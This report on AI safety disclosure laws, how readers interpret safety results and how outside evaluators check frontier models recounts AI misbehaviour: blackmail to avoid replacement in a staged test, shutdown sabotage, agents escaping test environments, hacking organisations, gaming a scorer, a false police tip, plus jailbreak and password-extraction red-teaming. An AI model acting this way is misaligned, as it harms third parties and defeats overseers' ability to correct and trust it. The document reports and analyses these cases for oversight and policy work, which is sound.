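Suppose a large developer tests whether its model helps novices with a laboratory task related to biological weapons. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards if the model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Of 40 people with the model, 14 succeed (35 per cent), compared with 8 of 40 without it (20 per cent). The estimated uplift is 15 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −4 to 34 points. The developer decides that the model has not reached the threshold. It releases the model in March 2028, when all these laws will be in force unless legislators change them.

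| | What the public sees | What officials receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A summary of the assessment and its result | A confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | By release; internal-use summaries normally every three months |
| New York | The same | The same | The same |
| Illinois | The same, in machine-readable form, and later a redacted audit report | Internal-use summaries and the redacted audit report | As above, with the audit report within 30 days of the developer receiving it |
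| EU (under the Code) | A summary of the model report, if necessary for assessing or reducing the risk | The full result, the method, sample outputs and the reasons for accepting the risk | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| China | Nothing about this study | A security assessment and algorithm filing for a public service | Normally before launch |

None of these laws treats the result as an incident, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

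In the three American states, the developer could truthfully write that it assessed the model under its framework and found the model below the biology threshold. But readers would not learn that the estimate was three-quarters of the way to the threshold or that the interval extended far beyond it.

The developer would take a greater legal risk by claiming that the model gives novices "no meaningful help", since its best estimate is that 15 more people in every 100 would succeed. It could defend the claim by pointing out that the interval includes zero, so the study did not find a statistically significant effect. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 9 to 21 points, and that defence would fail. The good-faith exemption may therefore protect a developer better if it runs a small study than a large one.

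In Europe, the developer would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable with an adequate safety margin. This would be difficult with an interval that reaches 34 points, and the developer might find it easier to apply the stronger safeguards. If a later study found an uplift of 25 points, the original explanation would no longer be valid. The developer would have to update its report and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. SB 53 does not require the developer to correct a release report, but repeating the old claim could violate the ban on misleading statements.

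### Whether liability makes reports more accurate

The argument for liability is that it discourages developers from giving false reassurance. A safety researcher who objects to a sentence in a draft system card can say that it may be illegal, which is harder for a manager to dismiss than a complaint about tone. California also bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general, so a company can't count on keeping a false statement secret.

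The fines themselves add little pressure in the United States. If California's attorney general detected and proved one misleading statement in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000 per statement. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in less than two hours. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of €20 billion is €600 million, so with the same chance of being caught, its expected fine would be up to €60 million.

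The opposing argument is that developers can also reduce their legal risk by saying less. A prosecutor or a rival can check a statement like "we estimate an uplift of 15 points", but would find it very hard to disprove "we consider the risk low". A company's lawyers may therefore remove the details that readers need most. SB 53 is vulnerable to this because it punishes misleading statements but requires few specific ones. The European model report is less vulnerable because leaving out a relevant test result would break the Code, but most of the report stays private.

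Anthropic's conduct in 2026 offers some evidence for each side. With SB 53 in force, Anthropic told the public in its August risk report only that the research speed-up was less than a factor of 2, which was accurate and hard to challenge, but uninformative. It was more open about the research-speed threshold in its S-1 than it had been in the Mythos 5.2 system card a day earlier. US securities law can make a company liable to investors for a materially false registration statement even if the mistake was honest, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be forthcoming in the S-1.

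Both documents come from one company, and liability may not explain either. Anthropic also cites commercial secrecy as a reason for withholding details, and companies that sell shares usually list every risk they can think of.

The incident reports filed in Europe may have left officials without an overall picture because the companies were guarded, or because the companies lacked the information themselves. Virkkunen told ECO that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January. Developers can't report what they don't know, so a legal duty to report would help in such cases only if it also led them to monitor their models better.

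California's filings are confidential, so they can't settle the question yet. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but with the details anonymised and combined. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

On this evidence, liability is most likely to improve the parts of a report that the law spells out, and to make developers more guarded about the rest. Legislators who want informative reports should therefore require specific facts, such as the estimate, its margin of error and the result that would have changed the decision. New York's new office may be able to require them by writing rules. An exemption for honest mistakes would then protect a developer whose estimate turned out wrong, but not one that left it out.

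## How customers, journalists and legislators read safety results

Readers can interpret a safety report differently even when it meets every legal requirement. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, Amazon told the US government that its researchers might have found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was, according to the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. The government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and two House members from each party asked the Commerce Secretary for information about the decision. In Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026), administration officials blamed Anthropic for not taking a recent executive order on cybersecurity seriously.

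Customers were concerned about access. About 200 firms lost access to Mythos on 12 June, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, argued that Anthropic had promoted Fable's safety testing so heavily that the jailbreak surprised officials. It would have surprised specialists less, because government testers had also got around the safeguards on an earlier Claude model.

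### What a business customer needs

A business choosing a model needs results for the version it will use, with the same settings and safeguards, on tasks like its own. An average in a system card may not apply to that business, which is again a problem of external validity. Suppose a card reports that a model gives unsafe advice in 2 per cent of test conversations, and the conversations are divided equally among ten subjects. The model could fail 1 per cent of the time on nine subjects and 11 per cent on the tenth. If the tenth is medicine, a hospital would face a failure rate more than five times the published average.

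How relevant a safety result is to a customer can depend on the safeguards in the product they use. After its models hacked real organisations during tests, Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. That finding should reassure a company that uses Fable 5, but not an organisation with access to Mythos 5, which runs without those filters.

Customers and safety researchers may need different numbers from the same test. A researcher worried about attackers, who can keep trying, needs to know the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. A company that wants an agent to get every refund right needs to know the chance that every attempt succeeds. Anthropic's guidance on agents treats this as a separate metric. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, its chance of succeeding in all of ten independent attempts is about 0.1 per cent.

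The guidance suggests that businesses building their own tests start with the checks they already do by hand, and that they test the model together with the software that runs it, because the results depend on both. Descript, which makes video-editing software, tests whether its agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. Its product team wrote the criteria, AI models do the grading, and people check the grades from time to time. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, added tests only after it had many users, and the work took three months.

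Anthropic claims that companies with their own tests can adopt a new model in days, while those without them need weeks. Anthropic sells the models and chose the examples, so this is weak evidence about customers in general. There is little public evidence on whether customers read system cards or change their plans because of them.

A system card describes past tests and guarantees nothing about a customer's own use, so a business that needs a guarantee has to get it in a contract. Anthropic already asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to sealing off the test environment, stating which systems the model may touch, and monitoring each run as it happens. It is preparing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5.

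Customers could ask developers for commitments, such as notice before a change to the model or its filters, and a deadline for reporting incidents that affect customers. The deadline matters because victims may not notice an incident themselves. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had hacked, the two it reached had not detected the intrusions.

### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

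In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. For one test, Anthropic's staff had placed the model in a fictional company and given it access to internal emails showing that the company would soon replace the model with a newer one, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation. They had designed the scenario to force the model to choose between accepting replacement and resorting to manipulation.

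The model often threatened to expose the affair, doing so in 84 per cent of runs according to Wilcox (2026) in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*. In a Fortune column the week after the release, Sharon Goldman described headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail".

The model did resort to blackmail, but a reader who saw only the headline would not know that the testers had set out to provoke it. Like red-teaming findings, the 84 per cent figure does not show what ordinary users will encounter, but it gives developers a reason to look for the same tendency in less artificial settings.

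Goldman praised Anthropic for publishing the blackmail test but worried that the reaction would lead other companies to disclose less. Another test in the system card, in which the model reported unethical users to the authorities, had drawn complaints that people could no longer trust the model or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI had each recently been criticised for releasing a model without a timely report, but a missing report is much less newsworthy than a blackmail attempt.

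Silence does not always protect a company, however. Goldman noted that Palisade Research, an outside group, had just reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, even after the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. A developer that keeps quiet about a problem avoids bad publicity only until someone else finds the problem and describes it first. This is a good reason for candour, but only if outsiders have enough access to find the problems.

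The blackmail result was still drawing criticism of Anthropic more than a year later. Wilcox's column, published after the company's stock market debut in 2026, listed it among the reasons Anthropic "has no business lecturing America" on responsible AI. He mentioned that the test was an extreme simulation, so better wording in the system card would not have helped much. Describing test conditions clearly can prevent misunderstanding, but critics can still use an accurate result against the company that published it.

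Other critics think Anthropic exaggerates the danger. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported the view that the company's warnings about its own AI were "pure hype". In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of taking an alarmist approach before the share sale (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). Developers have a commercial interest in making their models sound powerful, so readers have some reason to be suspicious. If a report gives the test's conditions, readers can judge the result without trusting the company's motives.

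Later coverage can obscure those conditions. Fortune (2026) wrote of another blackmail experiment that "across 16 models, Claude threatened blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios". Readers can't tell from this whether all 16 models were versions of Claude, or which one reached 96 per cent. Those who remember the earlier 84 per cent might also conclude that the problem had got worse, although the figures come from different experiments and the article was about a report in which Anthropic said it had fixed the behaviour.

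A short summary at the front of the Opus 4 card could have reduced the confusion:

> In a fictional scenario that we designed to provoke misconduct, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair in 84 per cent of runs. The scenario left it few options besides accepting replacement or manipulating someone. The result shows that the model can choose blackmail under this pressure, but the test did not measure how often it would do so in ordinary use.

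The summary should also give the previous model's rate in the same scenario, if Anthropic measured it, so readers can see whether the behaviour is new.

### How developers disclosed the 2026 testing incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 4 August AISI reported its own incident with Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas the models in Anthropic's incidents had it by mistake.

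Anthropic began searching for incidents on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, except for one it could not reach, and published its account on 30 July. But the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

In a full technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen unauthorised communication between models in late May but that nobody had escalated it, according to the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026). A developer can therefore disclose an incident within days of understanding it and still be months late. To judge a disclosure, readers need to know when the incident happened, when anyone at the company first saw signs of it, and when the company told the people affected.

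Journalists sometimes missed the difference between the two companies' cases. The headline of Zimmermann (2026), *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*, suggests a breakout, although Anthropic had written that its models made no deliberate attempt to escape. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that both companies' agents had "broken out of their environments". That was true of OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's had found the connection open. The difference matters because OpenAI's case shows that models can defeat a barrier, while Anthropic's shows what they may do without one.

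Anthropic's next post, on 31 August, produced three quite different stories. Reuters led with the news that the company had resumed external cybersecurity testing with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) emphasised the pause in its headline, and TechSpot emphasised the admission that Claude is not perfectly aligned. All three were accurate, but a reader might conclude from Reuters alone that the company had largely solved the problem, or from TechSpot alone that it had barely begun to solve it.

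### The letter to Congress

Legislators wanted to know who was responsible, whether there had been other incidents and whether the companies had told the authorities. Twenty-two members of the House wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with 17 questions and asked it to release the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

One of the lawmakers' questions concerned the weakest part of Anthropic's July account, the claim that the models believed they were in a simulation. Because of this belief, Anthropic had described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The evidence for the belief was mainly what the models had written in their reasoning, and the lawmakers pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether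 the company had checked in any other way that the models held this belief, for instance by examining their internal activity or rerunning the tests with changed evidence.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. According to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose list of criticisms thezvi reproduces, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic changed its explanation soon afterwards.

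| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Public post | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure |
| 24 August | Letter to members of Congress | A misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals |
| 31 August | Public post | A security failure and two alignment problems |
| September | Alignment assessment | Biased reasoning and recklessness, with the July claim about the models' beliefs withdrawn |

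In its September assessment, Anthropic reported experiments of the kind the lawmakers had asked about. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

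The sentence in the letter is easier to defend than it first appears, because even in September Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond the tasks it gave them. But a model can be misaligned without a secret goal, for example if it is willing to harm strangers to finish an exercise. A legislator deciding whether to regulate AI developers would most need to know why some of the models continued after seeing evidence that their targets were real, and the misconfiguration explains only how the models reached the internet.

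Anthropic attributed its July mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a fair excuse for a post published a week after the search began, but weaker for a letter sent 25 days later. According to Casar, the letter mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information about their results. Calvin writes that Anthropic later walked the letter back. Amodei accepted, in a reply summarised by thezvi, that the company could have handled it better.

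The letter could have been both cautious and informative:

> A misconfiguration gave our models access to the internet. We do not yet know why some of them continued after seeing signs that the systems were real. We are running experiments to find out and will send you the results.

Casar called Anthropic's reply "insufficient" on 2 September. Among other omissions, Anthropic had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year. Casar also asked whether the company could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic could not, and later that month it disclosed a fourth, from January.

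In October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, some on government websites. In one case, a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* quotes the company as saying that such cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both could be right, since a false tip may do little damage and the police would still want to hear about it promptly. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House told AI companies to notify affected parties.

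### Writing a plain summary

Developers can make accurate headlines easier to write by stating a test's conditions in the same sentence as its result, because people often repeat a single sentence without the rest. In June 2026 a remark by Senator Mark Warner spread online as a claim that Mythos had breached classified systems at the National Security Agency. According to IBTimes UK, Shashank Joshi, the *Economist* journalist who had quoted Warner, said the quotation was accurate but had lost crucial context as it spread.

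Anthropic's September assessment contains the material for a good summary. The company built a simulated hacking exercise, based on the Mythos 5 incident, that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. A summary for the public might read:

In a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models' output always correctly identified the exercise as simulated before the harmful action. We therefore do not know how often they would attack real systems, and these figures do not measure behaviour in ordinary use.

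The comparison keeps readers from treating 80 per cent as the rate for every Claude model and shows that the newer models still have the problem. The last two sentences explain the main uncertainty, which a margin of error would not cover. A margin of error and the number of runs would still help readers judge the gap between the models.

Developers should put their most worrying result on the first page, in words that a non-specialist can follow, because most customers and legislators lack the training to find a warning in the technical details. thezvi wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra was "screaming that things are horribly wrong, for those with ears to hear". David Robinson, who led the writing of that card, resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough.

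These recommendations are based on cases where readers misunderstood results, not on experiments with readers. A developer could test a draft summary by showing it to 20 people outside the company and asking them what the model did, under what conditions, and whether they would expect the same in their own use. If several answer that Claude blackmails 84 per cent of its users, the developer should rewrite it.

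Corrections should reach the people who received the original claim. A member of Congress who received the August letter may never read a long technical assessment published in September. Anthropic lists corrections at the front of its system cards. For letters and public statements, a developer could send each recipient a short note that quotes the old explanation and gives the new one, along with the evidence that changed it.

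## Checks by outside evaluators

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety evidence. Customers and legislators who can't check a system card themselves may be reassured that outsiders took part. But "outside experts evaluated the model" can describe four different kinds of work, and each supports a different public claim.

### Four kinds of check

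Outside evaluators can test the model with their own questions or repeat one of the developer's tests to see whether they get the same score. They can also read the developer's evidence and judge whether it supports the conclusion, or audit the company by checking whether it did what its own safety framework requires.

| Check | Access needed | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
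| Testing the model | The model, preferably with refusals and filters off, and enough time | "Outside testers tried to get the model to do this and failed" | Whether better testers would succeed |
| Repeating a test | The same items, settings, grader and model version | "The published score is accurate" | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| Reviewing evidence and reasoning | The unredacted report, internal data and answers from staff | "The evidence supports the conclusion" | Whether the company's data are correct |
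| Auditing against the framework | Records of decisions, dates and safeguards | "The company followed its own rules" | Whether the rules are strict enough |

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 18 per cent of a set of tasks related to biological weapons, and calls the risk low. One outside team repeats the test and also gets 18 per cent. Another team gives the model better tools and gets 60 per cent. A reviewer decides that even 18 per cent is too high to call the risk low. An auditor finds that staff used the model for a month before anyone ran the test, although the developer's framework required the test first. All four could be right, and a system card that mentioned only the first team's result would still be accurate.

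Reviewing the reasoning requires a lot of cooperation from the company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted versions of its report, shared internal materials, answered written questions and let METR interview staff.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, support for misuse, and the ability to undermine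 safety tests and oversight. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the system prompt and tried to make the model reveal it, for example by asking for an acrostic poem that spelled it out. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. In another example, however, Opus 4 recognised the attack but revealed the password while explaining that it would return nothing.

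The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when a user repeatedly pressed them to break the system prompt's instructions. But OpenAI's red teamers had found the user's messages by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed them to the others. Messages that worked on an OpenAI model wouldn't necessarily expose Claude's weaknesses, so OpenAI had expected Claude to do well.

The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, although in one scenario they matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for its AI grader's mistakes. In tests of scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge, o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off.

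In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's reasoning models performed well, while GPT-4.1 was more open to misuse. VentureBeat reported that both companies had found reasoning models, including Claude 4, to be resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI's own account was more mixed, with Claude less resistant than o3 and, in one scenario, more resistant without reasoning than with it.

OpenAI warned that the comparisons were not made under equal conditions, because each company knew its own models better and had more access to them. OpenAI had designed its tests to be difficult, so the results did not show how often the models would misbehave in real use. Bowman and colleagues also limited their findings to simulated settings with some safeguards turned off.

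Still, a competitor has good reason to look hard for faults, and it brings different ideas. OpenAI found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios useful, including one set on "Spirituality & Gratitude". The models were already public, so the exercise could not affect their release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. The exchange supports a claim such as "Claude Opus 4 protected a password as well as o3 in OpenAI's test", but not the claim that OpenAI found Claude safe.

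### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

Saying only that METR agreed with one of Anthropic's risk reports can be misleading. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR accepted that conclusion but wrote in its review, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Besides the report, METR had seen non-public information, some of it from an earlier review.

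METR's agreement is evidence that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause this kind of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's method would have caught a dangerous model. If the method is weak, a correct conclusion about Opus 4.6 is little reason to trust the conclusion about the next model.

In May, METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. Each came with an appendix on the differences between the two. Publishing both lets readers see what the reviewer thought before the developer responded.

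In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for research speed. The second judgement mattered more for what Anthropic had to do next. The two judgements are compatible because models should cross an early-warning threshold before the danger becomes high.

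METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, including the risk of a "rogue deployment". Assessing several companies together can help show whether a problem is limited to one developer or common across the industry.

### Investigating incidents

Outside evaluators can examine incidents as well as test scores. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help explain what had happened, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for the work. In August, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to find out how the test's scorer worked than to steal the answers.

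A count like this requires records of what the agents did, but explaining their behaviour requires more evidence. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents also includes interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Without the training records, an investigator can only guess why the agents were inclined to act as they did.

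METR's investigation helped Anthropic before METR reported anything. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, and then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned these for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An outsider's request for records can therefore improve a company's own checks, although here Anthropic still did the searching.

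All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Outside testing can itself create risks, especially since testers often use models without the usual cyber safeguards. These risks are a good reason for developers to demand secure test environments, but not to hide the results.

AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 had also led to unauthorised actions on live systems. AISI published its own incident report, while Anthropic left the case out of its September assessment and said it would examine the transcripts later. The public could therefore learn about the incident without waiting for Anthropic's explanation. As a government body, AISI does not need fees from the companies it tests, but it needs their cooperation to test models before release.

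### Time, versions and questions

SecureBio, the nonprofit that created the virology test, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR reports that it got four, even after reducing the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, independent testers often need at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

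Such a short test can still find a serious problem, but it provides much less evidence when it finds none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the rush on the companies having "all the bargaining power" and wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Waiting twenty business days (four weeks) after training ends would be difficult for developers that release models quickly. Anthropic released both Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Customers would also wait longer for improvements, some of which make models safer. A developer could give evaluators an earlier snapshot, but then they would not be testing the version it releases. A sensible compromise is to let them spend most of their time on the snapshot and repeat the most important tests on the final version. The report should state which version each result came from.

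The choice of questions also affects what outside evaluators can learn. Under a November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results). According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. Readers may learn a lot about that run from METR's findings, but not whether it was typical.

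### Who pays

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees from AI companies, but gets access and tokens from them. METR has disclosed that its free use of products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator that offends a developer might lose the access it needs for its next report, even if it loses no income.

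METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But CNBC reports that it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so money alone won't let it examine every developer closely.

In September, the consulting firm Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and Anthropic pays it for the work. The two companies also have a joint business group, set up under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Their concern is reasonable, because a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than its evaluation fee. Anthropic says it is paying because the work is urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from a common pool or from governments.

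Some legislators want governments to license evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, includes this idea, and California's governor signed two related bills in September. A licence could give evaluators some protection, but only if the government is willing to revoke the licences of those that approve everything. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom proposed the scheme, warned that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

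### Who can edit or block a report

The terms of publication differ widely, even for the same evaluator and developer.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and that they changed no conclusions after receiving the company's feedback. They call the review "relatively lightweight" because they based it only on Anthropic's internal report.

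Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's study of research speed, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

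McCandlish's reason is plausible, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to a competitor. But the redactions are an unusually large loss for readers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about some of it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion if they had been able to see the same evidence.

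| Work | What the developer controls | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | Could block or redact the review | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Could redact non-public information | Its main conclusions, and whether redacted evidence affected them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Can redact information in agreed categories, but has no veto | That it made redactions, described without revealing the content |
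| SecureBio's work for Anthropic | Must approve publication | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research's work at OpenAI | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

A developer that can block publication of an evaluator's report can mislead readers without changing a word of it. Suppose 10 per cent of models have a serious flaw, and an evaluator finds the flaw in 80 per cent of flawed models and never reports one in a sound model. If evaluators always publish, about 2 per cent of models with a clean report are flawed (20 of every 920). Suppose instead that developers hire three such independent evaluators for each model and, if any report is clean, publish only one clean report. At least one evaluator will miss the flaw in about 49 per cent of flawed models (1 − 0.8³), so about 5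 per cent of models with a published clean report are flawed. A public list of every evaluation a developer commissions would let readers ask about the two unpublished reports.

### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord, a one-page voluntary document in which they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

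In October, Anthropic followed its Accenture agreement with one for METR. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and model architecture details. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that they have company laptops, office space and the internal tools Anthropic uses every day. Anthropic compares the arrangement to placing examiners inside large banks. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish.

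OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is to send a team of six for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that the models have not tried to do so in internal use. A safety case depends on premises like these, so the work could test OpenAI's reasoning as well as its models. METR is to examine the training run. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

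thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. On the terms thezvi describes, this is well short of an employee's access.

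OpenAI says it worked out the rules with the evaluators to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and independence. It presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, since the accord commits it to much less than Altman promised. OpenAI also plans an eight-week follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect releases, so the first agreements may be a trial.

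The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in the autumn has made critics more suspicious. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But if other employees now fear talking to evaluators, as Balesni says they do, the evaluators will learn less, whatever their contracts allow.

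None of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The accord doesn't guarantee such a check either, because it lets a company choose an evaluator instead of an auditor. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer, since METR may publish findings about the company's practices as well as its models. Illinois will require independent compliance audits from January 2028.
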